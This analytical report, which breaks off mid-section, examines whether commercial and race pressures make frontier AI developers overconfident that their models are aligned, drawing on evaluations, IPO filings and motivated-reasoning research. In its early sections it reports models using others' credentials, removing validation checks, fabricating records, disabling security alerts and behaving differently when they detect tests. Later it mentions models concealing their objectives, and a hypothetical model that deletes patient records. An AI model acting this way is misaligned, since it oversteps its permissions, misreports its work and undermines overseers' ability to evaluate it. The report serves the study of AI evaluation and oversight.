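# How commercial and race pressures can distort AI developers' judgments that their models are aligned

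## What does it mean to be wrongly confident that a model is aligned?

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, train the most capable general AI models. Before a company releases a new model, its staff judge whether the model is aligned, meaning that it reliably pursues what its developers and users intend, even when nobody is watching or testing it. Because the company gains from the release, its staff may be more confident than their evidence justifies.

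A model can be misaligned without being hostile if it pursues its task in ways that nobody wants. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), a Spanish-language news report on OpenAI's December 2026 account of how it tests its models, summarizes failures of this kind that OpenAI's audits found. Some models used other people's credentials to finish a task. Others removed a validation check that stood in their way or fabricated records without telling the user. One agent, told by a user not to send Slack messages, switched off security alerts because it took them to be messages.

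### How companies assess alignment

An alignment assessment is the set of tests and arguments a company uses to judge whether a model is aligned. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) divides the testing into fixed evaluations, observation during training and use, and adversarial audits. A fixed evaluation scores the model's behavior on a set of tasks, such as whether it stops when a warning appears halfway through a job. In observation, people or other models read logs of the model's actions and the reasoning it wrote along the way.

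An audit is an open-ended search for bad behaviour, and most of the searching is now automated. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their tests on each other's models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half. An auditing agent built on Claude, Anthropic's own model, started from 250 prompts and invented situations to elicit bad behaviour from the model being tested. This produced about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 longer ones. A second copy of Claude then scored each conversation for traits such as flattery or willingness to help with a crime, and researchers read summaries and a share of the transcripts.

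The company then writes its judgment, usually in a system card, the document that accompanies a release. The judgment may be a phrase. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, for example, Anthropic wrote that it had assessed an earlier and more capable model, Claude Fable 5, as posing "very low alignment risk". Some cards also include work by outsiders. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, and by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that studies deception in AI models.

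Senior executives, including some who are also responsible for revenue, decide whether to release a model for use inside or outside the company, and the testers advise them. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, a group of staff reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. Anthropic's 2024 policy gave the decision to the chief executive and an officer responsible for the policy.

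### Calibration, and why it is hard to check

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often the judgment proves right. Suppose a forecaster makes twenty claims and says she is 95% sure of each. If she is well calibrated, about one will be wrong. If five are wrong, she was right only 75% of the time and was probably overconfident, meaning that she sincerely held more confidence than her evidence supported.

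Wrongly judging a model to be aligned matters more as companies rely on such judgments to decide how fast to develop AI, because overconfidence will lead them to move too fast. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in August 2026 that he expected confidence in safety to increasingly set the pace of AI development, in a statement that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted.

An AI company releases only a handful of major models a year, so its confidence is harder to check than that of a weather forecaster, who collects twenty results in a month. Say that one company has released eight models, each time 95% sure that the model would do no serious unrequested harm in its first year, and that nothing went wrong. If the 95% was accurate, the chance of this record was about 66% (0.95 multiplied by itself eight times). If the true figure was 80%, the chance was still about 17%. The record therefore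 favours 95% over 80% by roughly four to one, which is some evidence for the company's claim but not conclusive. A single failure among the eight would be even less informative, since the chance of that is 28% if the true figure was 95% and 34% if it was 80%.

Even that is generous, because it treats the eight releases as independent. The same people judged all of them using much the same tests, so one blind spot could affect every judgment. Higher confidence is even harder to check. If "very low" risk meant one chance in a thousand, confirming it by counting would take around 3,000 releases without a failure. If "very low" has no number attached, no definite failure rate would contradict it.

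Evidence that a model is misaligned also emerges slowly, because a flaw can have no visible effect until the model meets a situation that triggers it. A model that behaved well only while its developers could catch it misbehaving would, for some time, have the same record as an aligned one.

Developers also have no shared standard for what counts as a failure. OpenAI scores its models against the Model Spec, its own written description of how they should behave, and reports compliance of 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. Another company using a different document would get different numbers. Bowman and colleagues, who called the science of alignment evaluation "far from mature", warned that the absolute scores from their audits were not meaningful because they depended so much on a fairly arbitrary set of starting prompts, though clear differences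 between models generally were meaningful.

The best-supported claims are comparative. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its *Safety overview* (2026) called the model "better aligned" than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This was based partly on a simulation built on more than 54,000 tasks from the company's internal use of Codex, its programming tool, in which Astra drew about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour. That is decent evidence that Astra behaves better than Sol on such work, but it doesn't show whether the remaining misaligned behaviour is acceptable or how Astra behaves on other kinds of work. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

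### Where the evidence leaves room for interpretation

Any test samples only a few of the many situations a model will meet. OpenAI had this problem with an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. During limited, monitored use inside the company, the model did things that existing evaluations "had not captured", according to an OpenAI post that Mowshowitz quoted in July 2026. OpenAI paused internal use, wrote new tests from the incidents, and strengthened the model and its safeguards before restoring access. In a September 2026 essay for OpenAI, Pachocki described large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the company, and which become harder to interpret as the systems grow more capable.

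A further difficulty is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Researchers detect it from the reasoning a model writes out, or from activity inside the network that differs between tests and ordinary use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) argues that test results lose their validity if models behave differently in tests than in deployment, and current safety frameworks depend on those results.

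Six OpenAI models behaved worse in a safety test than in comparable real work, the opposite of the natural fear that a model will behave well when tested and worse afterwards. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, by the OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026), compared the models' behavior in a test of whether an agent respects warnings with their behavior in anonymized Codex logs. The gap ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to figures reported by Infobae. The models' written reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test runs, and also in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones.

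How the model interpreted the test's aim seems to have mattered more than whether it recognized that it was being tested. When its reasoning identified the aim correctly, it respected the warning 61.3% of the time. When its reasoning concluded that the aim was to resist malicious instructions hidden in its material, the rate was 22.8%, presumably because it mistook the warning for one of those instructions. Hsu and Arnesen also found that telling an agent only that it was under evaluation did not significantly change the results, while telling it the right or the wrong aim moved them a long way in opposite directions. The test cases were only approximately matched to real ones, and the sample was small, with six models from one company.

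A year earlier, Anthropic had found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 generally behaved unusually well once it recognized a test, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*. The model said it was being tested about 13% of the time in an automated audit. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with this recognition, misaligned behaviour increased in some cases, though the model still came out at least as aligned as its predecessors. Anthropic said it could not rule out that test recognition had affected its results.

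Research on whether models' awareness of being tested undermines evaluations is also mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier study in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would, which fits the null result in Hsu and Arnesen's experiment. It also cites Anthropic's report that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), the evaluator declined because the model mentioned being tested so often that the tests had become unreliable.

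A manager who reads a middling test score can reason that the test understates how well the model behaves in real use, or that it overstates it. Published data support both readings, and there is not yet a way to tell in advance which applies to a new model. Developers do not always choose the more reassuring one. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 4.8* that two of Anthropic's measures disagreed about whether the model was more test-aware than earlier models, and that the company trusted the one that made its own results look less reliable.

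### Four things that look alike from outside

Suppose a company called Calder is about to release a model. The model committed six serious violations in 2,000 simulated tasks, compared with fourteen for the model it replaces. Its reasoning mentioned a test in two runs out of five. The chief executive signs this announcement: "Calder 3 is our best-aligned model so far, and after extensive testing we judge it ready for release." Five months later, a hospital asks Calder 3 to free some disk space, and the model deletes a year of patient records.

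Suppose a careful reader with no stake in Calder, given everything in the file, would have put the chance of a year without serious harm at 80%. Here are three ways the chief executive could have come to sign.

She might have been sincerely overconfident. She reviews the six violations and finds that in one the instructions were ambiguous and in another a simulated tool was broken. Each explanation is reasonable. But she doesn't review the 1,994 passes as closely to see which ones happened because the model recognized the test. She ends up 97% sure. If she scrutinized the results unevenly because she wanted to release the model, that is motivated reasoning.

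She might have been gambling knowingly. In that case, she reads the file correctly, puts the chance that the model is aligned at 80%, and accepts the one-in-five risk because she expects a rival to release something worse within the month. When she calls the model ready, she means that releasing it is worth the risk, and she would say so to a customer who asked.

The statement could instead have been misleading. She might put the chance at 80%, know that customers will take "extensive testing" to mean near certainty, and choose the phrase for that reason.

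Calder's mistake would have been an honest error if the evidence had supported 97% confidence that the model was aligned. Suppose Calder's engineers had rebuilt the tasks with realistic material until the model hardly ever mentioned a test, and outside testers had got the same results. The 97% would then have been justified, even though the model turned out to be one of the three in a hundred that are misaligned despite such evidence.

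| | What the evidence supports | What she believes | What she would tell a customer who asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere overconfidence | 80% | 97% | 97% |
| Knowing gamble | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Misleading statement | 80% | 80% | 97% |
| Honest error | 97% | 97% | 97% |

A developer is overconfident when it believes its model is more likely to be aligned than the evidence supports, and deceptive when it claims more confidence than it has. In a gamble or an honest error, the probability of alignment that the evidence supports matches what the developer believes and states, but the gambler has accepted a lower probability. The public sees the same statement and the same lost records in all four cases.

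Private documents can distinguish some of these cases. A memo that gave 80% would show that its writer was not overconfident. Overconfidence and honest error are harder to tell apart, because the executive's memo would give 97% in both cases. They differ in the first column, what the evidence supported, which no one can look up. Someone has to reconstruct it, and after an accident the warning signs seem clearer than they were. Real companies are also messier than Calder. The testing team may be overconfident while the executive gambles on what the team told her, and a person who defends a gamble in public for long enough may come to believe their own claims.

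### The claim, and what would count against it

This report examines the claim that the people who assess and release models at frontier AI companies tend to be sincerely overconfident that their models are aligned, partly because of commercial and race pressure. Race pressure is the push to move faster because a rival may get there first. The claim would be wrong if these people are reasonably calibrated, or if they are overconfident for reasons unrelated to money or rivals, such as immature tests that would mislead someone with no stake in the result just as badly.

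A single bad incident is weak support for the claim that a company was wrongly confident, because well-calibrated companies will have some incidents too. A departing employee's warning is also weak support on its own, because the employee, rather than the company, may have misjudged the evidence.

Several findings would count against the claim. Outsiders without a stake might read the same files and be just as confident. Models might prove safer than companies had judged about as often as they proved less safe. Companies might be equally confident given evidence of the same quality, whether or not a rival was about to release a model. They might also hold models back at real cost when the evidence was merely doubtful. OpenAI's pause of its long-running model is some evidence of this, but it followed behaviour that staff had already seen. Pausing over an ambiguous test score would be stronger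 evidence of good judgment.

The comparison with outsiders has begun on a small scale. In November 2026, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* described a six-week project in which staff from Transluce, an independent research organization, will work on site to examine how well OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations capture behaviour such as deception. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reported that Apollo Research will also place a team of six inside the company for four months to assess claims that include "Training did not incentivize subversion". OpenAI may ask for confidential material to be redacted, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but objected that they will have less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September. If assessors who see most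 of what the staff see are about as confident as the staff, the claim that pressure distorts developers' judgment will be weaker, at least for one company that volunteered for the check.

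## How do money and rivalry push towards release?

AI companies earn most of their money from recent models, so a company that delays a release loses sales and may lose customers to a rival. The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which had to publish its accounts to go public in November 2026.

### What a delay costs

Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion in the same months of 2025, as Moran (2026) reported in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*. It took in $16.96 billion of this in the third quarter, 47% more than in the second, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

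Anthropic told investors in a draft IPO filing that new models drive customers' usage and therefore revenue, and it called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases "inherent to remaining at the frontier" (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*). More than 80% of its revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. A company that skipped a release would lose much less than 80% of its revenue, since many customers would stay with the older model.

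Anthropic's third-quarter revenue averaged about $5.7 billion a month. If a new model would have raised that by a tenth, each extra month of testing would cost about $570 million in sales. Anthropic would also have to keep paying for computing during that time. It will owe SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's company, about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI has delivered all the capacity Anthropic ordered, as Hindustan Times reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). Anthropic's commitments to all its suppliers total $895.4 billion, of which $69.8 billion falls due within a year. That averages $5.8 billion a month, slightly more than its monthly revenue in the third quarter.

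Anthropic could still afford to hold a model back for months. At the end of September it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, enough to meet those commitments, but not its other costs as well, for nearly two years without revenue. It would lose growth and its place in the market by delaying, but it would probably survive.

A developer's place in the market changes quickly. None of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has led for long, Yeni Şafak reported, and the research institute Epoch AI estimates that models anyone can download are about four months behind the best ones that users pay for. A company with a four-month lead that spends three months on testing has used up most of that lead.

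Anthropic's third quarter gives a rough idea of how much falling behind rivals can hurt a developer. Its growth fell from 145% in the second quarter to 47%. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown partly to customers disliking several of Anthropic's models while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra impressed them. Falling prices and the summer season may also have contributed, and 47% growth in three months is still fast.

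### Shares and staff

Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling shares at $83, and they opened at $111.50. An employee's shares worth $2 million at the offer price were worth about $2.7 million when trading began.

Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day, The Tech Portal reported, while most existing shareholders must wait up to 180 days to sell the rest. Until about mid-May 2027, many of the people who test and approve Anthropic's models will own shares they cannot yet sell. This gives them reason to want successful releases and to fear a public disaster. But the share price can respond to a release within hours, while a hidden flaw may take a year to appear. An employee who plans to sell in May gains from the release and may have sold before the flaw appears.

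Even employees who plan to give their money away can feel this pull, because a higher share price would let them give more. Some have pledged shares to charity, and Anthropic created a special class of voting shares that, according to Mowshowitz, it allots almost entirely in proportion to those pledges.

Anthropic's outside shareholders cannot order a release. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares, a company owned by the founders holds 50.1% of the ordinary votes, and a trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of the directors. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which must by law balance profit against a stated public purpose. Investors can still put pressure on it through the share price, which affects its staff's wealth and how cheaply it can raise money. Straight Arrow News argued in *Going public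 puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* that if OpenAI released a stronger chatbot, analysts might see Anthropic as slow and too cautious, even if it had made the right decision.

OpenAI filed confidentially to go public in June 2026, but Altman later signalled that it would not go ahead amid growing safety risks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Yeni Şafak gave a more commercial reason, that OpenAI would wait until 2027 to see how the market received its rivals, and both reasons may be true.

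### What Anthropic told investors about safety

Companies selling shares in the United States must disclose their risks, and Anthropic's list ran to more than 90 pages. Several of the risks concern the conflict between safety and speed. Anthropic wrote that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" relative to competitors without them, and that safety work is "resource-intensive" and draws on the same limited funds as computing power and expensive staff. It had said separately that about 6% of its computing for AI research went to safety in a sample week in July.

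Anthropic also described the weakness of its own tests. In the draft that Wang and Soni saw, it wrote that models' awareness of being tested is "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". Its ability to measure how aligned its models are "may decline" because models have become better at circumventing some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* includes the company's warning that, since its models now do much of its research, AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models".

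Lawyers write risk factors to protect a company from being sued for leaving something out, so these passages are weak evidence of how worried anyone at Anthropic is. They do make it harder for the company to say later that it had no reason to doubt its tests. If those tests are getting weaker and the company doesn't find better ones, its stated confidence in its next models should fall. If it doesn't fall, that would be some evidence of overconfidence.

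Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in a September essay that spending an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Ten days later, the company released a new version of its Opus model. Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that Anthropic will not slow down alone, and that it expects to lose to its rivals unless its models take over more of the work of building their successors. A company that thinks delay would make AI safer, but doesn't think it can delay alone, faces what economists call a collective action problem, and there is a simple model of it.

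### A model of the race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman set out the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Felstead (2025) cites the paper in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* to argue that US antitrust policy should leave room for AI companies to cooperate.

In a simple model of an AI race, several teams are trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The chance of disaster is one minus the winner's safety, so it is 30% if the winner chose 0.7.

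Each team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. The value it places on a rival's safe victory depends on the teams' enmity, which runs from 0 to 1. At an enmity of 1, a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster, and at 0.5 it is worth half as much as the team's own.

Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability, Team A is 0.2 ahead of Team B, and enmity is 0.5, meaning each team values a rival's safe victory half as much as its own. If A chooses safety of 0.6, B can win by choosing just under 0.4. Winning is then worth almost 0.4 to B, because it has almost a 40% chance of a safe victory. Letting A win is worth only 0.3 to B, because A's victory has a 60% chance of being safe and B values it at half. B therefore does better by choosing the lower safety level and winning.

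If A chooses 0.4 instead, B would have to cut its safety below 0.2 to win. Winning that way would be worth slightly less than 0.2 to B, and letting A win is worth exactly 0.2 (a 40% chance of an outcome worth half), so B has no reason to cut further. The most safety A can choose and still win is therefore 0.4, which is its lead divided by the enmity. The same calculation works for any lead, with safety capped at 1.

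| A's lead | Enmity | A's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 90% |

A small lead is dangerous because the team behind needs to give up only a little safety to overtake.

In the paper's model, the race surprisingly gets more dangerous as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. Suppose there are two teams, enmity is 1, and each team's capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.6. If neither team knows its own capability or the other's, each does best by choosing safety of 0.3, because the added risk of cutting further would outweigh the better chance of winning. The chance of disaster is 70%. If both capabilities are public, the lead averages 0.2, so the leader's safety also averages 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. A team that can see how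 far behind it is knows exactly how much safety to give up to catch up, so the leader has to cut its own safety to stay ahead.

Frontier AI companies seem closer to the public case, since customers and outside testers can compare new models soon after release. Their leads are also short. But the model's numbers don't apply to them directly. Nobody has measured the enmity between OpenAI and Anthropic, and several companies can share a market and release again a few months later, whereas in the model one company wins for good. The model also assumes that safety always slows a company down, but an AI system that reliably does what customers ask is easier to sell.

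### Where false belief would have to come from

In this model, everyone knows the risk. A leader who chooses 0.4 knows there is a 60% chance of disaster and goes ahead because the alternative seems worse. Calder's chief executive might have taken the same kind of gamble. The race explains why she would release a model she thought had an 80% chance of being aligned, but not why she would think the chance was 97%.

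For the model to produce sincere overconfidence, developers' beliefs about a system's safety must be able to differ from its actual safety. That assumption is easy to justify, since developers can only estimate alignment from tests that leave room for interpretation. The model also needs a reason for developers to overestimate safety more often than they underestimate it. Staff might read ambiguous results in the way that suits them, or remain just as confident after a deadline has cut testing short. The company might also have hired people who were less worried from the start.

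Competition can produce overconfident releases even when companies' estimates are right on average. Suppose that three companies each have a model with an 80% chance of being aligned, and they estimate that chance at 70%, 80% and 90%. If each company will release at 85% or above, only the one that guessed 90% releases, and it is overconfident. Economists call a similar effect in auctions the winner's curse, because the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the value of what was for sale. Having more companies makes the problem worse, because the highest of ten guesses is usually further above the truth than the highest of three.

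An outsider who looked only at released models would find overconfidence even if nobody's reasoning were distorted. To show that commercial pressure had affected judgment, the outsider would also need to examine the models that companies held back.

False confidence also makes the race more dangerous. Suppose that B in the earlier example overestimates its own safety by 0.1, while A judges everything correctly. B is more willing to cut safety because it thinks winning is safer than it is. A can then maintain safety of only 0.2, compared with 0.4 if B judged its own safety correctly, and the chance of disaster rises from 60% to 80%. In the formula, B's error has the same effect as reducing A's lead by 0.1.

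Gamblers and overconfident companies also need different remedies. If a company knows it is taking a large risk because of its rivals, an agreement that binds the rivals would let it slow down, as Amodei wants. An overconfident company might sign the same agreement and then test no more carefully, because it believes its models are safe.

### Reasons to hold back

Companies also have selfish reasons to be careful. Felstead accepts that they may have a profit motive to make AI safe if customers demand it or if they fear regulation, but argues that competition may distort this calculation.

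Lawsuits give developers a reason to be cautious. Moran reports that a coalition of advocacy groups is suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. But the threat weakens for the largest harms, because a company can lose no more than it is worth. Suppose a release has one chance in a thousand of causing $10 trillion of damage, an expected harm of $10 billion. A company worth $2 trillion would lose at most $2 trillion, so its own expected loss is $2 billion, and its owners could reasonably count only a fifth of the danger. Insurance may not fill the gap, since Anthropic warned investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident.

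Lawsuits over what a company knew could also discourage honest record-keeping. A memo estimating an 80% chance that a model is aligned would help colleagues, but opposing lawyers could use it as evidence, so staff may learn not to write such estimates down.

Anthropic told investors that a serious incident at any frontier company could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation on all of them. A careless company therefore bears only part of the damage from its carelessness, and the rest can fall on careful companies.

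Two customers account for about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026), so losing them over one disastrous model could be very expensive. Anthropic also warned in a filing that it might have to withdraw or retrain a model at significant expense if a problem emerged after release. But customers can quickly find out whether a model writes better code than its rival, while even its developer may struggle to find out whether it is aligned. Customers will therefore reward capability more reliably than alignment, and may reward the appearance of care as much as actual care.

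Skilled staff can leave too. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that more OpenAI researchers would have left if the company hadn't paused some of its model work in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September and, by Mowshowitz's count, over $6.6 million in yearly revenue per employee, so losing a good team would hurt the company.

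These incentives don't determine what a company will do. Days before OpenAI's pause, Anthropic said that its own most capable models didn't need one, provided that it followed the safeguards in its latest report. Both companies were preparing to list on the stock market at the time and faced much the same rivals.

On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised that the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure" and would take as long as it needed to be confident that its systems were safe (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). Keeping this promise would stop the company from releasing a model it still had doubts about, but it would not guard against overconfidence, because a company that was wrongly confident would already have met the condition.

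### Is the alarm advertising?

Some critics think AI companies exaggerate the danger to make their products sound powerful. They have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", according to Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). The article appeared days after Anthropic filed confidentially for its listing and then suggested in a blog post that the world might benefit from slower AI development. If the critics are right, what companies write about risk is a poor guide to what they believe, and their staff may be less worried than they sound.

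This is partly right, because a company that calls its model too dangerous to release widely is also claiming that the model is very good. But the warnings hurt the company in ways that an advertisement would not. Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research, an investment research firm, told the Los Angeles Times that small investors had "every reason to question" whether the company could grow if its models misbehaved. Some of the alarm comes from people who aren't selling anything. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and the company told investors that concern about catastrophic risk exists "within our organization".

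Mowshowitz, who has read the prospectus closely, makes the opposite complaint, that Anthropic plays down the danger to look like a normal company. This reading fits the document better, because the prospectus mentions extinction but mostly treats alignment as an ordinary engineering problem.

Even if the charge is true, it concerns how powerful and dangerous AI is in general. A company can exaggerate that and still be too confident that its own model is aligned. Doing both even helps sales, since frightened customers will want to buy from whoever seems most careful. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic's filing suggests that the company is best placed to deal with the risks it describes. Evidence that a model may be misaligned is much worse advertising, so marketing is unlikely to be why a company publishes it about a model it is selling.

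## How can people who want the truth come to believe what suits them?

Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence in a way that favours the conclusion one wants, usually without noticing. Calder's chief executive may have done this when she examined her model's failures more closely than its passes. So the staff of an AI company could all want the truth about a model and still be overconfident.

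### How a wish affects reasoning

Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, reviewed several decades of psychology experiments and distinguished between accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer whatever it is, and directional goals, where they want a particular answer. A person can have both at once. For example, a safety tester might want to find every flaw and also hope there are none.

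In Kunda's account, people who want to believe something try to build a case for it that would persuade a neutral observer, and they give up the conclusion if they can't. But their wish to believe it influences which facts and rules come to mind as they build the case. A student who wants to believe she will do well at university may remember more of her past successes than her failures. The successes are real, so her case looks sound to her, and she doesn't notice that she could have made the opposite case from other memories. Kunda calls this an "illusion of objectivity", a phrase she took from earlier researchers.

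People's wishes can also affect which principles they apply. In one experiment, Sanitioso and Kunda asked people how many sports competitions they would want to watch before predicting the final rankings. Only those who expected each competition to take a lot of effort to watch relied on the principle that several results together predict much better than one. The principle is correct, and it let them conclude that a small sample would be enough. Kunda acknowledged that they might just have thought harder about the problem. An AI company that loses sales with every extra week of testing has a similar reason to look for a respectable argument that a few tests are enough.

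Whether people like a conclusion also affects how they judge the evidence for it. Kunda gave people an article claiming that caffeine was a serious health risk for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found it less convincing than women who consumed little. Men's reactions did not depend on their caffeine consumption, and the difference among women disappeared when the article described the risk as mild. In a later study, Sherman and Kunda found that readers who were threatened by a caffeine study's conclusion rated its methods as less sound than other readers did, but still recognized which parts were stronger than others.

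Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) gave supporters and opponents of capital punishment two studies, one finding that it deterred crime and one finding that it didn't. Each side criticized the methods of the study it disagreed with, for example because the sample was too small. But when people had read only one study and had not yet seen a list of criticisms, they moved towards its conclusion whatever they had believed before. Kunda inferred that people accept unwelcome evidence only when they can't refute it.

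Alignment tests are easy to criticize, as the explanations for Calder's violations showed, and some of the criticisms will be correct. In their 2025 review, *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller noted that motivated reasoning seems particularly common when information is ambiguous and so easier to distort.

People can also bias their conclusions by choosing when to stop looking. Peter Ditto and David Lopez (1992) told people that a strip of paper and a drop of saliva would show whether they had a dangerous enzyme deficiency. They told some people that the strip would turn green if they had it, and others that it would turn green if they didn't. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. People who were hoping for green stared at it for much longer before accepting the result, according to Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision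 Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*. In another of their experiments, people turned over cards with unflattering information about a student until they felt able to judge his intelligence. Those who liked him kept turning over cards in search of something good, while those who disliked him soon stopped.

### What explaining away a warning does to the odds

Suppose a company's staff think there is a 20% chance that a new model is seriously misaligned. They have a test that flags 80% of misaligned models and 20% of aligned ones.

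If they tested a thousand such models, 200 would be misaligned, and the test would flag 160 of them and miss 40. It would pass 640 of the 800 aligned models and wrongly flag the other 160. Of the 680 models that passed, 40 would be misaligned, so a model that passes has a 5.9% chance of being misaligned.

Now suppose that staff look for an explanation whenever the test flags a model, and that half the time they find one that satisfies them, whether or not the flag was correct. They add 80 misaligned models and 80 aligned ones to the passes, so a model that the company reports as passing now has a 14.3% chance of being misaligned (120 out of 840). Staff who still believe the figure is 5.9% are overconfident, even though each explanation may have sounded reasonable.

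The company should keep re-examining flags, since half of them are false alarms. Suppose its staff do this well, dismissing half of the false flags but only a tenth of the true ones. They then clear 80 aligned models and 16 misaligned ones, and a model reported as passing has a 7.2% chance of being misaligned. The remaining flags are also more reliable, since 64% of the models still flagged are misaligned, compared with 50% before.

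Even these careful staff would be slightly overconfident if they treated an explained flag as a clean pass. Of the 96 models whose flags they dismissed, 16 are misaligned, or one in six. To keep that share at 5.9%, they would need to dismiss false flags at sixteen times the rate of true ones.

Staff could also repeat the test until the model passes. If they retest each flagged model once and accept a pass, and the second result doesn't depend on the first, the risk rises to 8.6% even though nobody has explained away a bad result.

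| What the company does with flags | Models reported as passing | Misaligned models among them | Risk after a reported pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts them all | 680 | 40 | 5.9% |
| Dismisses half, true or false | 840 | 120 | 14.3% |
| Dismisses half of the false ones and a tenth of the true ones | 776 | 56 | 7.2% |
| Retests once and accepts a pass | 840 | 72 | 8.6% |

The company could instead retest the models that passed and release only those that passed twice. That would cut the risk to 1.5% but hold back 288 of the 800 aligned models. Staff who want a release have a reason to prefer retesting the models that failed.

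In real tests, nobody knows the true starting risk for a new model or how many misaligned models a given test would catch. But the example shows that to interpret a reported pass, an outsider would need to know how many flags the test raised and how many staff dismissed, and would need some evidence that staff were more likely to dismiss false flags than true ones.

### When uneven scrutiny is reasonable

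Some researchers think that much of what looks like motivated reasoning may be ordinary good sense. Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand argue that many experiments can't tell whether people reject evidence because they dislike it or because it conflicts with what they already believed. If someone has good grounds for a belief, evidence against it is more likely to be faulty than evidence for it, so it makes sense to check the opposing evidence more carefully.

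The argument applies to alignment tests too. Suppose an engineer has good reason to think there is only a 2% chance that her model is misaligned, and the same test flags the model. Of a thousand such models, the test would flag 16 misaligned ones and 196 aligned ones. The chance that hers is misaligned rises to 7.5%, so she is right to suspect the test before the model.

However, the flag should also lower her confidence that the model is aligned from 98% to 92.5% until she finds out what went wrong. If she finds a plausible explanation and returns to 98%, she is treating that explanation as certain. A false alarm might delay the release by a month, but a misaligned model that passes might do much more damage, so she may need to check some of the passes even though most are correct.

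Her reasoning also depends on how she arrived at the 2%. Hutmacher and colleagues point out that relying on earlier beliefs is sound only if people formed those beliefs soundly. If the engineer is confident because her company's last five models seemed fine, and colleagues explained away the warnings about those models too, the same habit has produced both her prior and her reading of the new test.

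Experimenters have tried to separate the effects of beliefs from those of wishes. Kunda's caffeine study did so by including men, who presumably believed much the same about caffeine as women did but had nothing to fear from the article. In a newer study that Hutmacher and colleagues describe, Celniker and Ditto (2024) asked people whether they thought a policy worked and, separately, whether they supported it. The participants then rated the methods of an invented study of the policy, some without knowing its results. Both beliefs and wishes biased the ratings. This is good but not conclusive evidence that wishes matter, since people may believe a policy works partly because they support it.

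### What happens when people get a side at random

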